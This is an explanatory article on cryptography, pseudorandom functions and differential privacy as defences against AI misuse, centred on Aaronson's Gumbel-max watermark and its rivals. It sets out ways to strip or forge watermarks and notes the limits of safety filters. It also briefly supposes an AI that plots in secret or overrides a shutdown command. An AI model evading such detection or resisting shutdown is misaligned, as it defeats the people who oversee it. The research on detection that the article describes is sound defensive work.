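# Tools from theoretical computer science against AI misuse: cryptography, pseudorandom functions and differential privacy

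## Why the misuse is named first, and what the tools guarantee

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of which problems computers can solve, how much time and memory the solutions take, and which problems no feasible amount of computing can solve. Cryptography uses hard problems to protect information, so that anyone who wants to read an encrypted message without the key, or forge a signature, has to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve in feasible time. Differential privacy, a younger field, limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a calculation over many people's data. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to use both against the misuse of artificial intelligence, from machine-written essays that students hand in as their own to orders for dangerous DNA.

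These tools are attractive because they come with proofs. Engineers check most AI safety measures by testing them, and a measure that has withstood every attack so far may fail against a new one. A theorem also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they fit its assumptions. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance exactly who is attacking, what the attacker can see and do, and what counts as success.

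### From interactive proofs to term papers

Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, ran into this requirement in 2022, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, invited him to spend a year on the theory of AI safety. He told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the company's case rested heavily on a theorem from 1990, IP = PSPACE. The theorem concerns a conversation between a prover, which has unlimited computing power and may lie, and a verifier, which can do only short computations but can toss coins and choose its questions. It shows that the verifier can get the right answer out of a prover it does not trust for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (formally, an amount that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem). Aaronson gives the example of an alien that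 plays perfect chess. The alien could convince us in a short exchange that White has a forced win if there is one, but if there isn't, its answers would almost certainly fail our checks.

The method turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, NOT x becomes 1 − x and x AND y becomes xy, so a large logical statement becomes a polynomial, which can also be evaluated at other numbers. A prover who makes a false claim about the statement then has to defend a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier picks its test point at random from a million, the false claim passes that test with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

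OpenAI hoped to have a human act as the verifier and a powerful AI as the prover. Aaronson told Filan that he never got this beyond an analogy, because the arithmetic has to start from a mathematical statement that can be written out as logic gates. This is possible for "White has a forced win" but not for "The AI loves humanity". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking him in weekly calls for a mathematical definition of goodness, and Aaronson had little to report. Three years later he was still stuck on the same problem. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk from October 2025, he suggested that formalising "this AI will be nice" may be nine-tenths of the problem, though he still hoped for something from this direction.

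He got started on a smaller question, which was how people would actually misuse GPT, OpenAI's language model. Part of the inspiration came from trolls on his blog, who had been impersonating people with some skill, something a language model would make much easier. Impersonation, mass propaganda, personalised spam and bought term papers all depend on hiding the model's role in writing the text. That role can be defined without a theory of goodness, because whether a text came from GPT is a yes-or-no fact about its history. The project that followed was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the model's choice of words.

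In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, Aaronson said that most of the nefarious uses of GPT he could think of require concealing its involvement, so a watermark would address most of them at once. That was plausible for a model that mainly wrote prose. It applies poorly to models that find security holes or explain how to build a weapon, because the resulting program or instructions work just as well when everyone knows a model wrote them.

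In the lecture, he also gives his three conditions for a project. It had to be something OpenAI could deploy in GPT or another current system, it had to address a real safety worry, and theoretical computer science had to be useful for it. He had feared that nothing would meet all three. The list reflects his view that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because without them researchers can't tell when they have gone wrong. For years he thought that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, had neither. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E made experiments possible. He advised Filan's listeners to start with a problem "more annoying than existential" and then see which tools might help.

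### How a guarantee is built

Once the misuse is named, cryptographers follow a routine that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) described in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of a course at MIT: define the task, model the adversary, define what makes a solution secure, build the solution, and prove it secure under a stated assumption. The adversary is whoever the guarantee should hold against. In *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan asked what access the adversary has, what its goals are and how its success is measured.

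Cryptographers write the answers down as a game. A referee draws the secret keys at random. The adversary asks for whatever the stated access allows, such as signatures on documents of its choosing, and at the end a fixed rule decides whether it has won. The scheme is secure if no feasible computation gives an adversary more than a negligible advantage over chance. A computation is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length n. An advantage is negligible if, for any polynomial in n, it falls below 1 divided by that polynomial once n is large enough. Repeating the attack a feasible number of times therefore still leaves the advantage negligible.

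A change in access alone can make a true theorem useless. Vaikuntanathan's example is a way to compress long lists of numbers, such as those describing images, into short fingerprints by multiplying each list by a random matrix with fewer rows than columns. A lemma from 1984 guarantees that if someone picks two lists without knowing the matrix, the distance between their fingerprints will very probably be close to the distance between the lists. But because the matrix has fewer rows than columns, it sends some nonzero lists to zero. An adversary who knows the matrix can find one with ordinary linear algebra and add it to any other list, producing a very different list with the same fingerprint. Hiding the matrix does not help much, since Moritz Hardt and David Woodruff showed in 2013 that an adversary who only submits inputs and sees the results can recover a good enough copy.

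Most cryptographic guarantees also need a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that some problem has no feasible solution. The basic one is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to undo. One candidate is raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after dividing by another number. For example, 2 to the power 10 is 1,024, which leaves 14 when divided by 101. Finding the exponent from 14 takes some searching even here, and with suitable numbers hundreds of digits long, no published method lets an ordinary computer do it in feasible time. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan summarised how one-way functions can be used to build generators of random-looking bits, how those generators can be used to build pseudorandom functions, and how pseudorandom functions can be used for encryption, message authentication and watermarks. Other guarantees hold only while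 fewer than some number of the participants collude, or rely on a chip that keeps data secret even from the people who run it. The lecture warned that such chips can have bugs and side channels, and that their manufacturers shouldn't be trusted blindly.

The proof usually takes the form of a reduction. Suppose an online casino replaces its coin tosses with the output of a pseudorandom function, and some player can tell the new casino from the old one with an advantage of five percentage points. Then anyone could use that player to test whether a source is truly random or pseudorandom, by running the casino on the source and letting the player guess which casino it is. The test would have the same five-point advantage, which the assumption rules out, so no such player exists. The argument doesn't depend on how the player tells the casinos apart, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented.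 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan quoted the cryptographer Silvio Micali as saying "Either way, science wins" about the two possible outcomes, a secure scheme or a broken assumption.

### Four definitions

A pseudorandom function, or PRF, takes a secret key and an input and returns an output that looks random to anyone without the key. Anyone with the key can compute the same output again. With one key, "Tuesday" might give 0.413 every time and "Wednesday" 0.902. Knowing Tuesday's number does not help an outsider guess Wednesday's. In the game, the referee secretly picks either the PRF with a random key or a truly random function, which assigns an independent random output to each new input. The adversary may query any inputs and must then guess which function it was given.

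One bad candidate for a pseudorandom function takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit input, and flips every bit of the input where the key has a 1. Any single output looks perfectly random. But two inputs that differ only in their last bit always give outputs that differ only in their last bit. A truly random function would do that with a probability of 1 in 2^128, so two queries are enough to tell the candidate from a random function and win the game.

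The PRF game is a special case of computational indistinguishability. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible computation can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time can be told apart by counting heads, because over 100,000 tosses the biased coin gives on average 1,000 more, a difference of about six standard deviations. The output of a good generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits is computationally indistinguishable from 1,000 fair coin tosses, although it is statistically far from them because the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings. An adversary with unlimited time could detect the difference by trying every seed, but at a billion billion seeds a second that would take about ten trillion years.

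With a PRF, anyone who can check an output can also produce one. A digital signature separates these two abilities. The signer signs with a private key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the everyday example of a browser, which uses a signature scheme to check that it has reached the authentic website. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes, the public key is the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and the private exponent is 7. To sign the message 2, the signer computes 2^7 = 128 and keeps the remainder on division by 33, which is 29. Anyone can check the signature by computing 29^3 = 24,389 and confirming that the remainder on division by 33 is 2, the original message.

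The adversary in the signature game has the public key, may request signatures on messages of its choice, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message it did not request. The toy scheme fails because 33 is easy to factor and because a forger can work backwards. The forger picks the signature 5, cubes it to get 125, and divides by 33 to get the remainder 26, so 5 is a valid signature on the message 26. Real RSA signatures prevent this by signing a scrambled digest of the message, so the forger would have to find a message with the right digest. Even a perfect signature shows only that the holder of the private key signed this exact text, which may still be false.

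Differential privacy, or DP, deals with a leak that no key can stop. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a certain disease, and an outsider already knows the answer for every patient but one. The exact count gives that patient away, so the hospital adds random noise. Call the noisy procedure M, the data set D, and the same data set with one record added or removed D′. The procedure is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

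Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that one person's record has little effect on the output, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For the count, the hospital can add noise from the Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε. One patient changes the count by at most 1, which changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so δ is zero. The published count is off by 10 on average at ε = 0.1, and by only 0.5 at ε = 2.

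Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person's record is in the data, which is odds of 1 to 99. With δ at zero, seeing the result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so the outsider's estimate can rise to at most about 7%. At ε = 8 it can rise to about 97%, so the label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. The bound comes from the noise and needs no hardness assumption, so it holds whatever else the outsider knows and however much computing power they have. It applies to one record at a time, and for someone with five records in the data the factor is e^(5ε). Differential privacy also doesn't prevent people from learning general facts from the data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who never took part.

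### A target that resists

Each of these definitions depends on something mathematical: whether the adversary guessed the right source, whether a signature on a new message verifies, or how far apart two probabilities are. In a similar definition for harmful answers, the adversary is a user who wants harmful help, the access is a chat window, and the adversary wins if the model gives a harmful answer. The definition then has to specify which answers are harmful. A nurse and a poisoner may ask in the same words which common medicines are dangerous together, and the same reply serves both, so a test that looks only at the text has to treat them alike. They differ in what they mean to do, and there is no secret key that marks this difference and no neighbouring data set to compare with.

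After going through a series of attacks on AI safety measures, Vaikuntanathan remarked that the field still has no definition of alignment. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan listed as an open problem how to formalise "doing what humans want" so that the definition stays stable when a system optimises for it. Companies train filters that may catch a great many dangerous requests, but the evidence for these filters is a test score. A paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, used cryptographic assumptions to prove limits on what filters separate from the model can guarantee. The course's general advice after an impossibility proof is to weaken the definition of security, weaken the adversary or look for new assumptions. For misuse, a weaker definition often means replacing harm in general with something a computer can decide, such as whether a DNA order matches a sequence on a list.

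### When an assumption fails

A hardness assumption can fail if someone finds a better method of attack, and in 2026 AI systems started finding such methods. In July Anthropic reported that its researchers, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

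More serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had found, while testing its own unreleased models, flaws in cryptography on which internet security now depends. The flaws have always been in the schemes' mathematics, so patching software will not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, since those use different mathematics. On 2 December the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, had advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. On 8 December *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*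 (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography.

If that is right, the damage to the tools is uneven. Many signatures now in use rely on elliptic curves, and so do many protocols in which two parties compute a PRF together. A PRF that one party computes alone usually relies on a cipher such as AES or on a hash function, not on elliptic curves, and the DP inequality relies on no hardness assumption. The reductions also remain valid, because they prove only that a design is secure if its assumption holds. Engineers can often rebuild a design on a different assumption. Past traffic is harder to protect, because anyone who stored it in encrypted form years ago can read it once they have the method.

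The replacements are not certain to be secure either. Several of the NIST standards rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that using the attack against the current standards would take far more computing resources than the best earlier attacks, which are already well beyond practical reach. The assessment was written by a group of cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results two weeks before. The group recommended continuing the transition at the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another.

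Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) welcomed the new attacks, arguing that confidence in cryptography has to come from withstanding scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. By the same reasoning, an assumption that people have attacked for forty years deserves more trust than one that a few specialists have looked at, and new applications tend to need new assumptions. For example, Vaikuntanathan's repair for the fingerprints above depends on a recent conjecture about random matrices because the familiar assumptions do not suffice, and Vaikuntanathan asked the audience whether they could break it.

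### The objection from alignment researchers

Some alignment researchers think this work addresses the wrong danger. In his 2025 talk, Aaronson said colleagues tell him they care more about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity than about stopping undergraduates from using ChatGPT for term papers. He replied that watermarking raises a deep and general question: in what senses, if any, can one stamp an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable as coming from it? In 2023 he had given Filan a broader answer, asking how people would align a superhuman intelligence if they cannot even keep GPT from giving out bomb-making advice. He compared work on present misuse to work on P versus NP, the best-known question in his field, where researchers have solved many problems that seem to lie on any path to an answer but do not know how long the path is.

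The comparison works only if AI becomes dangerous gradually. Aaronson expects dangerous abilities, including deception, to grow gradually and to appear in clumsy forms first. He conceded to Filan that a sudden jump to an AI that plots in secret would seem to him an impossible problem. The question about stamping an AI does not depend on gradual progress, but the answers so far assume a weak opponent. A student can already remove Aaronson's watermark by asking for the essay in French and translating it with software, and a model might override a secret shutdown command in its own weights without ever finding it. Against a stronger adversary, each tool needs a new game and a new proof. Aaronson said that after a few years of looking for what theory could do for alignment, he had no systematic answer, only a collection of problems where it had helped or plausibly could.

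## AI text passed off as human writing: the pseudorandom watermark

Aaronson's watermark, his main project at OpenAI, is aimed at people who hide GPT's part in a text. They might want to hand in an essay, fill blogs with on-topic comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, or incriminate someone by imitating their style. They can use the model like any other customer and may change a few words before publishing the text. Whoever checks it afterwards doesn't know the prompt and may not have access to the model.

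### Logs and classifiers

OpenAI could store every answer its servers send out and search the archive when someone asks about a text. Aaronson said in his 2022 lecture that serious criminal cases might even require this, but he saw two difficulties. The first is that even a service that answers only yes or no could violate privacy, since anyone could submit a guess about what other people use GPT for and see whether it matches. Filan wondered whether it would help to store only hashes, which are short codes computed from the text, as websites do with passwords. Changing one word changes the whole hash, so the company would have to match short snippets to catch an edited essay, and each match would reveal a little more about somebody else's conversation. The second difficulty is that some texts match by chance. The archive may well contain the first hundred prime numbers, but that doesn't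 show that a student who lists them used GPT.

Classifiers need no archive and no help from OpenAI. A developer trains a second model to tell human writing from machine writing, using examples of both. By early 2023 Edward Tian, an undergraduate at Princeton, had released a classifier called GPTZero, and OpenAI had released one too. Aaronson told Filan that these tools did better than chance but were far from reliable, and that people had found passages of Shakespeare and the Bible that the tools attributed to a machine. He expected a given classifier to make more errors as language models improve, because training pushes their output closer to what a person would write. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, add that a classifier's accuracy depends on the kind of text, so nobody can guarantee in advance how often it will mislabel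 human writing as machine-generated.

For chatbots, Aaronson's forecast looks wrong so far. His *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026) says that he now mainly sends worried colleagues to Pangram, a commercial classifier. A comment under the post quotes an explanation of why Pangram works. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect because they approximated the whole range of human writing, whereas the later training that makes chatbots useful also gives them strong preferences, which Pangram detects. If that is right, the forecast failed because developers stopped training models purely to imitate people. Another reader complained that Pangram had attributed much of a children's book by the reader's wife to a machine. One anecdote is weak evidence about the error rate, but an author whose work is flagged this way has no calculation to check. A watermark requires the provider's cooperation,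 but its error rate on human writing follows from the randomness of a secret key and does not depend on who the author is.

### Choosing the next token

GPT writes one token at a time from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The neural network assigns each token a probability, and ordinary software on the server then draws one at random. Aaronson changed only how the software makes this draw.

Call the probability of candidate token i p_i. The server feeds the last few tokens and the candidate i into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. If all the candidates were equally likely, the server could take the one with the largest r_i, and a user without the key would see a fair draw. Unequal probabilities call for a handicap, so the server chooses the token with the largest value of

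r_i^(1/p_i).

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a high power makes it small. For a token with probability 0.01 and an r of 0.99, the result is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. An unlikely token is therefore chosen only if its r is extremely close to 1.

Suppose the candidates are "river", "road" and "wall", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the PRF returns 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The three values are

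- river: 0.60^(1/0.5) = 0.60^2 = 0.36
- road: 0.75^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.38
- wall: 0.90^(1/0.2) = 0.90^5 ≈ 0.59

The server writes "wall", although the network gave it the lowest probability of the three. It would have chosen "river" if that word's r had been above 0.77. Over many different contexts, it chooses "river" half the time, "road" 30% of the time and "wall" 20%.

The proof uses a standard fact about exponential random variables, and Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, write it out. Treat the r_i as independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and define

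Z_i = −ln(r_i) / p_i.

The logarithm of r_i^(1/p_i) is −Z_i, so the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is the one with the smallest Z_i. For any z ≥ 0, Z_i exceeds z exactly when r_i is below e^(−p_i z), which has probability e^(−p_i z). This makes Z_i an exponential variable with rate p_i, like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, p_i times a minute on average. Token i wins if its alarm goes off first. To find the probability of that, multiply the density of Z_i at z by the probability that every other alarm is still silent, and integrate:

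Pr[i wins] = ∫₀^∞ p_i e^(−p_i z) · ∏_{j≠i} e^(−p_j z) dz = ∫₀^∞ p_i e^(−z) dz = p_i.

The exponents combine to −z because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1.

*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) considers every rule that gives each token a value depending only on its own p and r, then picks the token with the largest value. Among the rules that stay consistent when two tokens are merged into one, only Aaronson's, or a relabelling that ranks the tokens in the same order, preserves the probabilities. Statisticians have long known an equivalent procedure as the Gumbel-max trick, and most papers call the scheme the Gumbel-max watermark.

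The server's numbers actually come from a PRF, but users cannot feasibly distinguish them from truly random ones, by the same reduction as for the online casino. This argument requires a fresh input to the PRF at every step, which ordinary text does not always supply.

### Finding the mark without the prompt

Without the prompt, nobody can reconstruct the probabilities p_i. The detector doesn't need them, because each r depends only on the key, the token and the few tokens before it, all of which are at hand. It recomputes the r of every token in the text and adds up

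ln(1/(1 − r)).

A token with an r of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score, one with 0.9 adds 2.3 and one with 0.99 adds 4.6.

Someone who writes without the key cannot favour tokens with a large r, so the r values in their text are uniform between 0 and 1. Each term of the score then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, so the score for T tokens has mean T and standard deviation √T.

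In marked text the winning tokens tend to have a large r. Take four equally likely candidates. The server picks the largest of four uniform numbers, so the token's term is the largest of four exponential variables with mean 1. Its average is easiest to see with four light bulbs whose lifetimes follow that distribution. The first bulb fails after 1/4 on average, the next after a further 1/3, then 1/2, then 1, and the total is about 2.08. In general, a chosen token of probability p adds H(1/p) on average, where

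H(x) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t^x)/(1 − t) dt,

which for a whole number n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If the token was certain, p is 1 and H(1) = 1, the same as in unmarked text.

Watermarked text of 100 tokens, each chosen from four equally likely options, scores about 208 on average. Unmarked text of the same length scores about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Fernandez and colleagues show that the score of unmarked text follows a gamma distribution exactly, so the probability that it reaches 208 is about 2 in 10^17. A normal approximation would understate this probability so far above the mean.

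### How much text it takes

Marked text is much harder to recognise when the model had little choice of tokens. Suppose nine tokens in ten are forced and the tenth has two equally likely options. H(2) is 1.5, so every tenth token adds an extra 0.5 to the score on average, or 0.05 per token of text, while the forced tokens add only noise. After T tokens, the marked text's expected score is 0.05T higher than that of unmarked text, and the standard deviation is √T. The difference reaches three standard deviations when √T = 60, at 3,600 tokens, which is several pages. If the threshold is set at three standard deviations, about half of all marked texts still fall below it at that length.

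Aaronson's theorem covers such cases in general. Let δ be the average entropy per token and α the probability of error that the checker will accept. (Two equal options amount to one bit of entropy, four to two bits, and a forced token to none.) The number of tokens required then grows as

(1/δ²) · log(1/α).

The δ² appears because the marked text's lead grows in proportion to δT, while the noise grows as √T. Each token adds roughly δ to the lead, up to a constant, so the lead reaches k standard deviations when T is about k²/δ². The chance that an unmarked text scores k standard deviations too high falls roughly as e^(−k²/2), so the k² needed for a false-positive rate α grows only as log(1/α). In the two examples, the entropy is 2 bits and 0.1 bits per token, a ratio of 20, so the theorem predicts that the lower-entropy text needs about 400 times as many tokens. To reach three standard deviations,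 the text with four options at every step would need about 8 tokens, and the other would need 3,600.

Raising the confidence of detection takes comparatively little extra text, and a school would need high confidence. At a threshold of three standard deviations, a university that checks 50,000 honest essays would still wrongly flag about 70 of them. Lowering the false-positive rate to one in a million raises the length needed in the low-entropy example from 3,600 tokens to about 9,000.

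Real text lies between the two examples. Li and colleagues recorded 4,997 next-token distributions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in about 30% of them a single token had a probability above 99%. Aaronson gives the example of "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT gave "hill" a probability above 99%. Fernandez and colleagues tested the scheme on 1,000 prompts with Guanaco-7B, a small open chatbot, at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. With one false positive allowed in 100,000 and about 150 usable tokens per answer, the detector recognised 71% of the marked answers at a temperature of 1 and 43% at 0.8. At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the most likely token, so it cannot add a mark.

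When a reader of the 2026 post asked whether program code has enough entropy for the watermark, Aaronson replied that most code does, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing and can write a + b or b + a. The reader objected that formatting tools remove much of that choice and that models copy the conventions of the existing code. The theorem alone cannot settle the question, which requires measuring δ on real code.

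A better score can somewhat reduce the amount of text needed for detection. Li and colleagues showed that Aaronson's sum is not optimal by their measure of efficiency and derived a score that does better when no token is close to certain. A checker who has the model and the prompt can also weight each token by its probability. Fernandez and colleagues found that this gives far stronger evidence, but that editing the text reduces it to the level of the original score or below. No score can detect a watermark where the model had no choice of tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that if a watermark preserves the model's distribution and the text is nearly deterministic, any detector's false positive rate and miss rate add up to almost 1, which is about as good as flipping a coin.

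### Repeated contexts

Aaronson compromised on n-grams of five tokens, so the PRF takes the four preceding tokens and the candidate. Replacing one token spoils up to five terms of the sum, its own and those of the next four. If someone changes every tenth token, half of the five-token stretches survive, but if they change every fifth, none do. If a person changes one word in K, Aaronson's rule of thumb is to make n as large as possible while keeping it below K.

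Short contexts often recur within a text, and this makes the watermark repeat its choices. The same four tokens always produce the same r for each candidate, so if the probabilities are also the same, the server always picks the same token. Suppose a context occurs twice in an answer, and each time the model has the same two equally likely continuations. Ordinary sampling picks the same word both times in half of all cases, while the watermark always does. Changing the key can change which word is picked, but the word still repeats. The scheme is therefore distortion-free at each step, but over a whole text only if no context recurs. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the effect easy to see when they asked for a list of 20 movies, where every line begins much like the one before.

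For the same reason, a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same answer twice. Aaronson suggested to Filan that the server could make some of its choices truly at random, which restores variety but weakens the watermark. Christ, Gunn and Zamir solved the problem in theory in 2023 by lengthening the context until it contains enough entropy that it almost never recurs. Their scheme is undetectable even after many queries, but longer contexts make the watermark easier to destroy by editing the text.

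Repetition can also cause detectors to flag writing by people who never used a model. Fernandez and colleagues ran detectors on 100,000 unmarked texts from Wikipedia with ten keys, and found far more false positives than the standard formula predicts. Part of the error came from using a bell curve to approximate the distribution of scores for short texts. The rest came from repeated n-grams. If an n-gram happens to score high and appears thirty times, the detector counts it as thirty independent pieces of evidence. A different watermark's detector gave one unmarked entry full of line breaks a p-value of 10^(−21), meaning that chance alone should almost never produce such a score. When the researchers used the exact distribution and counted each n-gram only once, the measured false positive rates matched the theory for every context length above zero. A school that uses such a detector should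 insist on both corrections.

### Secret or published keys

If OpenAI published the key, anyone could run the detector without asking the company. But a cheating student could run it too, and keep changing words until the score dropped below the threshold. Anyone could also write something vile using words with a high r and present it as GPT's work. Filan's example was a rival company that builds an abusive chatbot and watermarks its output to discredit OpenAI.

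A secret key makes both attacks harder, but outsiders then have to trust the company to report the result honestly. Filan imagined police asking whether a letter that helped a terrorist attack came from GPT. If the true answer would get OpenAI into trouble, OpenAI could pretend to run the detector and say no. Aaronson wanted a watermark that works like a digital signature, with a private key for inserting the mark and a public key for checking it, but in 2023 he did not know how to build one. A user who only wants to prove that GPT said something does not need such a watermark and could, for example, link to a copy of the conversation on OpenAI's site.

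### The green list

In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a scheme that shifts the probabilities themselves. At each step a keyed hash of the preceding tokens divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The server multiplies the probability of every green token by e^b, for some boost b, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the next token at random as usual. The detector counts the green tokens. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens has about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)), and a marked text has more.

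Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, one of them is green, and a boost of 2 multiplies the green token's weight by about 7.4. If the unlikely token is green, its probability rises from 10% to 45%. If it is red, its probability falls to 1.5%. The average over the two cases is 23%, more than twice the original 10%, so changing keys doesn't remove the distortion. In exchange, the operator can adjust the strength of the mark, and the same prompt can produce different answers because the final draw is still random.

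*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) compared the two schemes on 5,233 prompts with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the unmarked model, so a value far from that of ordinary sampling suggests distortion. The win rates show how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, preferred an answer to the one the unmarked model gives at temperature zero. The last column is the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, for texts of 25 to 250 tokens.

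| Method | Perplexity | Win rate, one answer | Win rate, best of three | Marked text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.50 | 49.6% | 65.3% | – |
| Aaronson's scheme | 2.81 | 45.3% | 45.3% | 97.9% |
| Green list, b = 1 | 3.37 | 50.1% | 67.0% | 86.9% |
| Green list, b = 2 | 3.69 | 47.9% | 64.1% | 97.0% |
| Green list, b = 4 | 5.81 | 26.0% | 41.2% | 99.8% |

Aaronson's scheme gains nothing from three attempts because all three answers are identical. Its perplexity is also well below that of ordinary sampling, probably because contexts repeat. A scheme that preserved the distribution of whole texts would not show this gap. The figure for Aaronson's scheme in the last column includes a correction for length that Bahri and Wieting added. With his raw sum and one threshold for all lengths, it drops to 71.7%. On this test, a green list with a boost of 2 is about as good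 at detection as Aaronson's scheme and still gives varied answers, so the exact proof for single tokens matters less in practice than one might expect. A boost of 4 makes the mark almost unmistakable but ruins the writing.

Aaronson's scheme does better than a green list on tasks with a right answer. Fernandez and colleagues tested LLaMA models on six benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics and programming. The smallest model averaged 20.5 points without a watermark, 20.4 or 20.5 with Aaronson's scheme, and 19.1 with a green list at a boost of 1. For a model about four times larger, the green list lowered the average by only about half a point. People now use newer and far stronger models, and the trend suggests that the loss would be smaller still for those.

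### The prototype at OpenAI

Aaronson devised his scheme in the autumn of 2022, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype. In the November lecture, Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. If "reasonable" means three standard deviations at 300 tokens, the detector's average lead on GPT's text was about 0.17 per token, between the 1.08 and 0.05 of the two worked examples. He also conceded that paraphrasing the output with another model would defeat the watermark.

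Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future releases of GPT. The slides for *Reform AI Alignment*, a talk he gave in May 2023, list a "non-deployed prototype" and a paper in preparation. The paper never appeared, because by the time he sat down to write it, other researchers had absorbed the scheme and moved on. The published proofs are therefore in their papers. OpenAI's leadership decided against deploying the watermark. According to Aaronson, they worried mostly that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor that didn't watermark, though Google and Anthropic later adopted schemes derived from his.

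## Making a watermark survive editing and resist forgery

A student who hands in a chatbot's essay wants to remove the watermark, while someone who wants to blame OpenAI for a racist pamphlet wants to add it to text that GPT never wrote. The Gumbel-max scheme fails against a student who edits enough words and against a forger who has the key. Cryptographers define a separate security game for each adversary.

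In the robustness game, the adversary may ask the watermarked model for as many answers as it likes. It wins by producing a text that is close to one of those answers but that the detector misses. In the unforgeability game, it has the same access and wins by producing a text that is far from every answer it received but that the detector flags. The designer must choose a measure of closeness, such as the number of words that differ.

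Most papers have proved only soundness, a weaker protection against false alarms, which means that the detector almost never flags a text written independently of the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, object that this guarantee doesn't cover text written by anyone who has seen watermarked text. That includes slanderers, as well as honest authors who ask a chatbot for ideas and then rewrite them thoroughly.

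### Undetectable watermarks

Besides resisting editing and forgery, a watermark must leave the model's writing unharmed. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) gives the strictest version of this requirement. A user has two chat windows. One always leads to the original model. The other leads either to the original model or to the watermarked model with a random key, and the user has to guess which. The user may send any prompts, choosing each one after reading the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no feasible computation can guess correctly with more than a negligible advantage over chance. No feasible quality test can then detect the watermark, because the user could use such a test to make the guess.

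Their scheme treats text as a string of bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4's vocabulary. At the start of an answer, the server samples bits as usual and adds up their entropy. A bit with probability 1/2 adds one bit of entropy, and a bit with probability 1/4 adds two. Once the total passes some security level, say 128, the opening is almost certain to be unique, and the server uses it as an input to a PRF. To choose bit number i, it computes u = PRF(opening, i), a number between 0 and 1, and writes a 1 if u is at most the model's probability for a 1. The next answer has a different opening, so it gets fresh numbers even if the prompt is the same.

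The detector has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possible endpoint. For each one, it recomputes the numbers u and adds ln(1/u) for every 1 in the text and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. The average score per bit is 1 for unmarked text and 1 + H·ln 2 for marked text, where H is the entropy of the bit, so marking a fair coin toss raises the average by 0.69.

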